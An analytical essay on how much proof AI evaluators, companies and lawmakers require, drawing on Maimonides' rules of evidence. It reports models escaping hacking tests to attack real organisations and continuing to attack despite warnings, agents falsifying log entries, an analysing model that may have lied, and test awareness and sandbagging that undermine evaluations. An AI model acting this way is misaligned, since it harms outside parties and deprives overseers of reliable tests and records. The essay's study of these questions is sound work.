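Anthropic measures test awareness in its audits by looking inside the model as well as at what it writes. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that, by this measure, awareness shaped a real choice in 43 percent of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36 percent for the earlier Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that the company gives little or no indication of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair, because nobody can correct a result for test awareness without knowing the direction and size of its effect.

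Evaluators could once hope to notice such problems by reading a model's reasoning and watching what it did, but this is getting harder. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

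### How sure repeated testing can make anyone

If one test is unreliable, evaluators can run several. Suppose a system is 10 percent likely to be dangerous before testing. Each test catches 90 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones, so a dangerous system is 18 times as likely as a safe one to test positive. If the tests' errors are independent, each positive result multiplies the odds of danger by 18. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 2 to 1 after one positive result, 36 to 1 after two, 648 to 1 after three and 11,664 to 1 after four. Three positive results put the probability of danger at 99.85 percent, just short of the 99.9 percent needed for near-certainty, and a fourth takes it past that threshold.

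Tests of the same model often share weaknesses. The same team may have written all four, or the same faulty software may mark the answers. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw that makes every test come out positive, whether or not the system is dangerous.

| Positive results in a row | Probability of danger if errors are independent | Probability of danger with a 1% chance of a shared flaw |
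|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 66.7% | 62.7% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 87.9% |
| 3 | 99.85% | 88.9% |
| 4 | 99.99% | 88.0% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 79.8% |

Because the tests may share a flaw, repeating them can't raise the probability that the system is dangerous above about 92 percent. Imagine 1,000 systems like this one, each tested separately. A hundred are dangerous and 900 are safe, and the flaw affects the tests of about nine of the safe ones, which will test positive every time. Even if the tests caught every dangerous system and made no other mistakes, only 100 of the 109 systems that always tested positive would be dangerous. To reach 99.9 percent, evaluators would have to reduce the chance of a shared flaw to below about one in 9,000.

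The probability of danger also falls after the third positive result. A working test misses one dangerous system in ten, so a long unbroken run of positives suggests that the tests are broken. The probability of danger is about 98.6 percent after three positives and one negative, because the negative result rules out this flaw, compared with 88 percent after four positives.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. By their figures, if a line-up has a 1 percent chance of being biased against the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make his guilt 95 percent probable. They connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, which Maimonides kept in his code, that the accused goes free if all the judges in a capital case vote to convict. In their model, a unanimous vote to convict by 23 judges suggests that something went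 wrong with the trial and leaves guilt barely more likely than not.

*When consensus acquits* explains the rule differently, as protection against an outside power that controls the court and can dictate a unanimous verdict. Maimonides' judges may have had neither reason in mind, but under both explanations, unanimity is evidence about the court as well as the accused. When every score is alarming, evaluators would likewise do well to treat the scores as evidence about the evaluation as well as the AI system.

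Shared flaws cause the opposite problem for a developer trying to prove that a model is safe. Suppose one dangerous system in 20 would pass every test, because it sandbags or because the testers have all overlooked the same trick. Of the 1,000 systems, five dangerous ones would then always pass, along with at most 900 safe ones. However many tests a system passes, the probability that it is dangerous stays above about 0.5 percent, so the developer can't prove to near-certainty that it is safe. If these figures are roughly right, neither side can reach near-certainty, and whichever side bears the burden of proof will always lose.

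The figures are invented, and nobody has good ones to replace them. Measuring what share of dangerous systems a test catches would require a large collection of systems already known to be dangerous. Evaluators can at least make flaws shared across tests less likely by using different methods and separate teams.

### An experiment with 153 novices

An uplift trial avoids some of these problems by measuring what people manage to do instead of what a model can write. The largest public one on laboratory biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in the summer of 2025. It gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a real laboratory for eight weeks. They worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless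 virus as a stand-in.

The researchers divided the participants at random into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) finished the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most noticeably at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent, though even this gap was not statistically significant. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical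 task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, a slight hindrance, to 2.62.

The same kinds of model had outperformed experts on written biology tests. This supports Stanovsky and colleagues' complaint that benchmarks can't validate safety, although here a benchmark would have exaggerated the danger. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the users rather than the models.

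The trial was also too small to measure the AI's effect reliably. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. But an attacker might be more determined than a paid volunteer and have better tools. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

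Some developers had added safeguards to models of that generation before anyone had proved the models dangerous. The trial certainly counts against the idea that those models could turn most beginners into virologists, but it is weaker evidence against smaller effects that might have justified the safeguards. Suppose someone had thought it 10 percent likely that the models tripled a beginner's odds of finishing, and 90 percent likely that they made no difference. The trial had a 27 percent chance of missing a tripling. If the models made no difference, it had about a 95 percent chance of producing a null result, at the usual level of significance. A null result should therefore lower the 10 percent to about 3 percent. If the worry was a doubling, it should fall only to about 7 percent.

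If we treat that effect as the danger, we can compare these figures with the thresholds from the earlier filter example, which used invented costs. The narrow filter was worth adding if the chance of danger was above 1 percent. The chance is still above that after the trial, so the filter is still worth having. The clumsier filter needed a chance above 9.9 percent. It barely met that threshold before the trial and no longer does, so the developer should remove it.

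A developer who removes a filter after a trial with a null result was not necessarily wrong to add it, just as Maimonides' rescuer was not wrong to cast a net that caught only fish. But a null result is a reason to reconsider a precaution, and anyone who would keep every filter regardless of what the trials found is no longer responding to evidence.

A null result also goes out of date. Two new models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory, and the results were published six months after the last session. By December 2026 the models in the trial were far behind the best available, so its findings provide little evidence about the newer ones.

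### What would count as an eyewitness

The closest equivalent to Maimonides' witnesses would be a record of a model actually doing the dangerous thing. Several such records came to light in 2026, after models escaped from hacking tests and entered the systems of real companies. Until then, people had largely had to infer whether a model would attack a real outsider to finish its task.

These records were hard to find. In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, but the search had missed a set of runs. In August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic reported in September that it had then searched about 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents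 and nothing else as serious.

UK AISI found another incident in its own tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people or organisations.

To investigate the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, work on its premises for six days. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. This is far more evidence than any court gets from two witnesses, but it had gaps. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information from the report, although METR says the report notes any important removal. Agents had falsified some entries in about 7 percent of the records. The investigators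 found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones.

The investigators also had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the attacking agents ran on the same model. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes in its analysis and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. Jewish law does not accept testimony from relatives of the accused, and using a model to analyze agents that run on the same model raises a similar concern.

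Unlike human testimony, the records let investigators restart a model from any point, change what it has seen and watch what it does next. Anthropic did this with the most serious of its four incidents, which also involved Mythos 5. Stronger hints that the target was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

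Järviniemi and colleagues did the same with the UK AISI incident. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the test. With all 16, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it still attacked every time. When they then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. This is about as close as anyone has come to the warning that Jewish law required before an execution, though the warning was in the model's own notes, not its instructions, and the reruns were simulated.

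People still disagree about what the intrusions mean, though everyone agrees they happened. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation. It now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards whatever let them continue, and says it should not have relied on Claude's own statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. Maimonides did not let courts execute people based on their confessions, and a suspect's excuses should be treated with at least as much caution.

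McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos soon after the July disclosure, treats both the OpenAI and the Anthropic incidents mainly as failures to contain a test. One of the METR investigators, however, calls the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. If the problem was containment, the remedy is to disconnect the tests from the internet, and the models may need no further restriction. But isolating the tests better won't protect anyone once the models are in use if the problem was the models' behaviour. Anthropic thinks isolation would have prevented its incidents, but also that Claude should have behaved properly without it.

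The incidents are also fairly narrow evidence, like the record of an ox that gores only on Sabbaths, because the models were doing hacking exercises with their usual safeguards off. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

This proof also came late. Anthropic learned of the January incident seven months afterwards. It had not found misalignment this severe in its checks before release, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no solution within the rules and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. A company may be able to repair most of the damage from a break-in once it knows about it, but in biology, the equivalent of an eyewitness would be someone who had watched a person make a weapon with a model's help.

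## How much proof companies and governments now require

Leading AI developers add safeguards on much weaker evidence than someone having made a weapon with their model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all done this since 2025, sometimes while acknowledging that they did not know whether the model was dangerous. A government usually has to prove more to stop a model against its developer's wishes.

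### Safeguards for an unproven danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The company's policy required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them, as Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains. The safeguards were filters on a narrow range of topics and better protection of the model's weights against theft. Anthropic began preparing them when its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

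Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, only that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the company's policy let it apply a higher standard of protection than it was sure the model needed, and that it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Anthropic did rule out the need for the next level of protection.

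This is a rule-out standard, like the one Maimonides applied to most burglars.

Part of the evidence came from an uplift trial described in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved. Anthropic chose the internet as the comparison because it is the easiest alternative for a would-be attacker to get.

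The internet group scored 25 percent on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic's system card, the test report published with the model, gives two cut-offs. A multiple of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and a multiple of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

Taken at face value, Opus 4's result was within both limits. But the groups were tiny, and individual scores typically differed from the average by about 13 percentage points. If each group had nine people and the trial were the only evidence, the true multiple could plausibly be from about 1.7 to 3.6, with roughly a 30 percent chance of being above 2.8 and almost no chance of being above 5.

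Anthropic wanted to be confident that Opus 4 was below the threshold before releasing it without a filter, and a 30 percent chance of being over the lower cut-off is far too high for that. Had Anthropic required near-certainty of danger before adding a filter, it would have released Opus 4 without one.

The cut-offs were rough. Anthropic derived them from a simple model that treats making a weapon as a series of steps and assumes AI help raises the chance of success at each. The trial also graded written plans, and Hong and colleagues later found that AI gave novices no significant advantage at completing the core tasks in a real laboratory. Epoch AI asks whether Anthropic's evaluations support its decision. The evaluations would be weak evidence that Opus 4 could help a beginner build a weapon, but Anthropic only needed them to show that it couldn't confidently rule this out.

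The decision also had fairly minor drawbacks. On the invented figures used earlier, a filter on a few topics was worth adding at a 1 percent chance of danger. It's less clear that Anthropic would have accepted a 30 percent chance as sufficient reason to keep Opus 4 off the market.

Few companies had comparable evidence. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

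### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical, in a policy called the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. Models that reach High need safeguards before release, and those that reach Critical also need them during development.

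In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. The company said it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and called its decision precautionary. In February 2026 it likewise released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, with safeguards for High capability in hacking, although it had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level.

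"No definitive evidence" is vaguer than Anthropic's "cannot rule out", because it could describe a model that is 90 percent likely to be dangerous or one that is 5 percent likely to be. Anthropic's phrase at least makes clear that doubt counts toward treating the model as dangerous. The two companies did much the same thing at about the same time, which suggests that their staff had similar standards of proof in mind and worded them differently.

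Google DeepMind tries to avoid the problem with an early warning. Its Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", the levels of ability at which a model could do severe harm without added safeguards, and its evaluators set a lower "alert threshold" for test scores. The gap is meant to leave time to prepare before a later model reaches the critical level. In August 2025 the company reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of its model that reasons for longer, had enough knowledge of some stages of weapons development to reach the alert threshold. The company had not established that the model had reached the critical level, but it added safeguards as a precaution.

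An alert threshold gives testers an easier question to answer. They may argue for months about whether a model can help a terrorist, but they can usually agree on whether it scored above 70 percent on a test. If the threshold is far enough below the real danger, a company can be nearly certain that the alert is justified and still act early. It is hard to choose how far below to set it. Suppose each new model gains 10 points on a test and real danger begins at 80. An alert at 70 goes off one model before the danger. But if a new model gains 25 points, the score can go from 60 to 85, and the alert goes off only when the model is already dangerous.

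### The higher threshold in late 2026

By late 2026, Anthropic had largely stopped arguing about the lower biology threshold. Its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5 treats that model as able to help with chemical and biological weapons that already exist. The higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, is still an open question. In November, the company judged that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

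The results for an earlier model show how a system might pass the lower threshold but not the higher one. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology uplift trial in which average scores ranged from 27 percent for the control group to 68 percent for the best-equipped group. People using Mythos Preview did better than people using the older Opus 4.6, but they still averaged 4.3 critical failures each, which would presumably prevent them from producing a working virus, let alone a new one.

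Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each major model release, agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, but he doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The alert system has the same weakness. Each reassuring result makes the next model look safe only if progress is gradual, and a company finds out whether a model's ability has jumped by testing it after it exists, perhaps after staff have begun using it.

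OpenAI has moved towards making its own teams argue for safety. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, introduces safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release. Google DeepMind had adopted safety case reviews in 2025 for models that reach its critical levels. Under a safety case, the people who want to go ahead have to persuade the reviewers, so inconclusive evidence should stop them.

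The reviewers who decide whether an AI system is dangerous work for the company that built it, which could lose billions if they decide it is. This conflict of interest makes their decisions hard to trust, however strict their rules of evidence. Reviewers do sometimes rule against their employers, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for falling short on safety, but outsiders cannot easily tell how often they should have.

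### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, focuses on "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

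The law applies without proof that a model poses such a risk. A developer's duties depend on how much computing power it used in training, and the heavier duties also depend on its revenue. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risk, publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The state can fine a company that breaks these rules but gets no new power to take a model off the market. It makes sense that the law doesn't require evidence of danger first, since companies mostly just have to provide information.

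New York nearly went further. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden a large developer to release a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The bill set a low standard of proof for reporting, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident once they knew enough for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after she and legislators agreed to rewrite it on the model of California's law. The rewrite kept the 72-hour limit but dropped the ban on unreasonable risk.

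The European Union's AI Act puts the burden of proof on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that create "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, much as Maimonides presumed that lions were dangerous. A developer can avoid the extra duties only by presenting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model is an exception.

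The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it agree to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must set the criteria in advance and leave a safety margin for the limits of their evidence. This is close to a rule-out standard, but it allows some risk, and the developers themselves judge whether that risk is acceptable. Under a separate standard, the Commission may require a developer to reduce a risk when an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", which means more than a hunch but much less than 99.9 percent certainty.

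### Two American bills

The federal government has no comparable law. Its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 followed no published standard of proof that Anthropic could have tried to meet. According to Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, a new voluntary testing programme was not due until July, and everything officials had said suggested that Anthropic could release the model.

On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill that would create a formal procedure (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept limits on state AI laws. The Institute for Law & AI reports that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos helped persuade Trahan. The bill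 was before a House committee in September, when Semafor reported that only a separate Senate bill, whose text was not public, had a chance of passing before 2027.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as California. It gives the Secretary of Commerce a two-stage process for suspending or restricting a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

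1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a "preliminary determination" that the risk exists. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless there is no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To keep the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons.
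4. A final order lasts 90 days. Renewing it takes a new finding, based on the facts at that time.

The order can cover part of a model's use or certain groups of users, and the Secretary must lift it once the risk has passed. The provisional stage is a lot like Maimonides' rule of jailing a man whose victim may still die, because the restriction can begin on a guess but needs better evidence to last longer.

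The bill does not define "adequate evidence". Under American contracting rules, the government can temporarily suspend a contractor suspected of wrongdoing on "adequate evidence", which there means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts borrowed that meaning, the Secretary would need less proof than the more-likely-than-not standard of ordinary civil cases requires. People who sue a licensed evaluator over deaths or injuries caused by its wilful misconduct must meet the higher "clear and convincing" standard, so the bill protects evaluators from a mistaken verdict better than it protects models.

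A more basic ambiguity is in the word "risk". Suppose experts prove beyond dispute that a model adds a 2 percent chance of an attack that kills thousands. The Secretary can truthfully find that the risk exists, even though the attack is unlikely. Now suppose experts think there is a 20 percent chance that another model makes such an attack almost inevitable. That model is about ten times as dangerous in expectation, but a strict judge could say that nobody has proved it poses any risk, because it is probably harmless. A more relaxed judge would say that the one-in-five chance is itself a material risk. Under the second reading, the government has to prove little more than that its uncertainty is reasonable. Neither California's definition nor the bill's specifies which reading applies.

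"Imminent" is also ambiguous. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, which may include a present risk of a disaster that is not itself near. For example, a model that anyone can use today could pose a present risk of an attack next year.

For the largest developers, the bill also requires government-licensed independent evaluators to assess whether a company keeps risk to an acceptable level. Risk is acceptable under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, considering the probability and size of both. This test is nearly the same as the cost formula, and an evaluator who applied it honestly would require different amounts of proof for different restrictions.

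In its June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous releases, with rules designed to prevent overreach. On October 16, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control.

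The two bills differ more in who decides than in the size of the disaster. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to issue an order. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the independent evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. So a judge who thought the Secretary's reasoning was sensible but wrong would let the order stand under the FRONTIER Act but refuse it under Anthropic's draft.

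Anthropic's draft also requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complained that it does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. Read literally, the draft would count the harm from a false alarm and treat the harm from a miss as zero, so no amount of proof would be enough to block a model. A court would probably not go that far, because the department's whole case would be about an impending catastrophe. But an instruction that mentions only the harm of blocking a model is bound to push judges towards leaving it alone.

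*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal policy team, defended the draft bill. Cimino said courts should apply "a meaningful standard" because the power to halt a model is substantial and needs guarding against abuse. He also said the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and compared the plan to existing emergency procedures for dangerous workplaces and chemicals.

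Mowshowitz objects that workplace hazards are ordinary dangers, while some AI mistakes can't be undone, so the government should be able to take a model down before arguing about it. He points out that the workplace law Cimino had in mind already lets the government get a temporary order without notifying the employer. He also expects the evaluator, chosen by the company, to be the government's only source of information from inside it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI worries that evaluators without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks.

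Hashim thinks Anthropic's business interests prevailed in the draft, and describes it as the work of a company trying to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. After the June order, Anthropic has an honest reason to want a judge involved, as well as a commercial one. Hashim also says the draft has better provisions on company security and escaped models than the FRONTIER Act does.

The FRONTIER Act would not fully remove that worry. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and an official chosen by the Secretary could run the hearing. A Secretary with a grudge could therefore keep a safe model off the market for about six weeks without convincing anyone outside the department. The bill limits the damage by forbidding a second provisional order on the same facts. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep.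 Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill's procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk, which would rule out another unexplained letter on those grounds.

On balance the two-stage design is better. It requires little proof for a short restriction and more for a long one, and a wrongful 45-day suspension is easier to repair than a pandemic. Its weakness is that no independent party reviews the evidence during those 45 days. Congress could fix this by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or so while the order stays in force, as courts already do for people held before trial.

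Cimino said Anthropic would revise the draft's limits on state laws and was open to changing the thresholds, which it had taken from California. Mowshowitz thinks those thresholds are too high and cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which hundreds of AI agents took part. The attack killed nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion of damage.

### Whether to wait for evidence

These arguments about wording stem from an older one about whether governments should regulate AI before they have good evidence of harm. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published in February 2026, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI abilities change faster than evidence about their risks arrives. Governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed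 to serious harm.

In *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published in *Science*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) argue that scientific understanding should guide AI policy. Much of the article is about getting evidence faster. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, protect outside researchers who look for flaws, and monitor what happens once people are using a model.

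Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) are more suspicious of the phrase "evidence-based". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they agree that evidence is irreplaceable but argue that setting the bar too high leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure leave less evidence than familiar ones, and companies control much of what outsiders can see. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They list 15 policies that would help governments find evidence, such as requiring developers to register their models and report incidents.

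The tobacco comparison shows that a demand for proof can be insincere, but an insincere demand can still be justified, because the evidence may really be missing. Early evidence on AI has also misled people in both directions. It led them to overestimate how much the models of 2025 would help novices, and it gave little warning of the break-ins of 2026.

Despite their titles, both papers want governments to make companies produce information now. They leave open what to do about a model that might be dangerous while the evidence is still coming in, and the burden of proof matters a great deal in that period. If the government has to prove danger, a developer benefits from running no uplift trial, because the government then has no results to use. Under a rule-out standard, a developer that runs no trial has to keep its safeguards on, so it has a reason to pay for a good one. It also has a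 reason to design a trial that its model will pass, so someone else should check the design.

If the government had to prove with near-certainty that an AI system is dangerous, it would need more evidence, and less would be available. Maimonides' court did not have this problem because witnesses to a murder were usually independent of the accused, whereas people with evidence about an AI system often work for the company that developed it.

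The table compares the current rules and the two bills with the near-certainty proposal.

| Actor or rule | Trigger | Required proof | Who bears the burden | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 (2025) | Possible significant help to people with basic training in making weapons of mass destruction | Inability to rule the danger out | Developer | Narrow filters and tighter security |
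| OpenAI, "High" capability | Possible meaningful help to a novice, or serious hacking ability | Less than "definitive evidence" | Developer, in practice | Safeguards before release |
| Google DeepMind, early warning | A test score at the alert threshold | The score itself | Developer, in practice | Preparation and precautionary safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Computing power and revenue | None about danger | Nobody | Published frameworks and reports of incidents |
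| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Mostly as in California | None about danger | Nobody | Much as in California, with incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Training above 10²⁵ calculations | "Sufficiently substantiated arguments" to escape the duties, and a determination that risks are acceptable | Developer | Risk assessment, and no release if the risks are unacceptable |
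| European Commission, stepping in | An official evaluation | "Serious and substantiated concern" | Commission | An order to reduce the risk |
| FRONTIER Act, provisional order (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Preliminary determination, then "adequate evidence" if the developer asks for a hearing | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction for up to 45 days |
| FRONTIER Act, final order (bill) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding with facts and reasons | Secretary of Commerce | Suspension or restriction for 90 days, renewable |
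| Anthropic's draft bill | Foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe | Enough to persuade a court that owes the government no deference | Commerce Department | A court order blocking the model |
| Near-certainty proposal | Any capability or misuse finding | About 99.9 percent | Whoever wants the restriction | Any restriction, however light |

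## When people and companies are accused of misuse

Most AI laws and company policies are about what a model might do, but a misuse finding is about what a particular person or organisation has already done, and the accused loses something as a result. Maimonides' rule should therefore fit misuse findings better than it fits anything else in AI, although that depends on who is punished.

### Who is on trial

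Suppose an AI developer discovers that a customer used its model to break into a hospital's computers. The developer can ban the customer. A government might also blame the developer, perhaps for ignoring warnings about that customer, and fine it or stop buying from it. The developer or the government could also restrict the model so that nobody can use it that way again.

Proof that a customer misused a model is not proof against the developer or the model itself. Logs may show beyond doubt which account sent the commands, but they don't show whether the developer was careless or whether the model did anything a free hacking program couldn't have done. The June 2026 order against Fable 5, for example, cut off every user because of what one person had apparently shown the model could do.

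A wrongly accused user or developer may lose work, money and a good name. A model has no livelihood or reputation, so the case for a high standard of proof before restricting it has to rest on what people would lose.

### How users lose their accounts

Anthropic learns of possible misuse from its own detection software and from people who report it, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). The strength of the evidence varies widely, even within one kind of offence. In the first half of 2026, the company sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of child abuse material in the United States. In 12,614 of them, software had matched an uploaded file to the digital fingerprint of a known image. Another 2,018 came from a classifier, a program trained to recognise uncatalogued material of this kind. A match is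 nearly as strong as eyewitness evidence that the file was uploaded, though it doesn't show who uploaded it, while a classifier's result is only conjecture.

Those figures come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), which also counts banned accounts and appeals. The table compares the report's numbers with those for two earlier periods, the first from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025).

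| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of all bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Some of these people were not accused of anything sinister. Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or for signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and it does not break down its totals by reason.

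Anthropic gives no error rate for its bans and doesn't describe the cases it overturned, but the appeals allow a rough estimate. If users who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, about 1.2 million of the bans in the first half of 2026 would have been wrong. That is probably far too high, because innocent people have more reason to appeal than someone running hundreds of fake accounts. The 42,000 overturned bans are probably too low an estimate of the wrongful bans, since some innocent people give up and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal.

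Even the low figure fails Maimonides' standard. If every ban had been 99.9 percent likely to be right, at most about 11,400 of the 11.4 million would be expected to be wrongful. Anthropic reversed nearly four times that many. Some of those reversals may have been second chances for guilty users, but nearly three-quarters of them would have to be for the bans to meet the standard.

To appeal, a user logs in with the banned account and fills in a form, which goes to Anthropic's safeguards team. No AI Lockout, an anonymous campaign against account bans, wants every appeal to get "a real review, a real reason, and a way back". The campaign shows that people are unhappy with their bans, which doesn't mean the bans were wrong, but it is right to ask for reasons. A user who doesn't know which conversation caused the ban can't explain that it was, say, homework for a security course. A detailed explanation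 would also teach attackers what to avoid, but a company could at least name the rule and the date.

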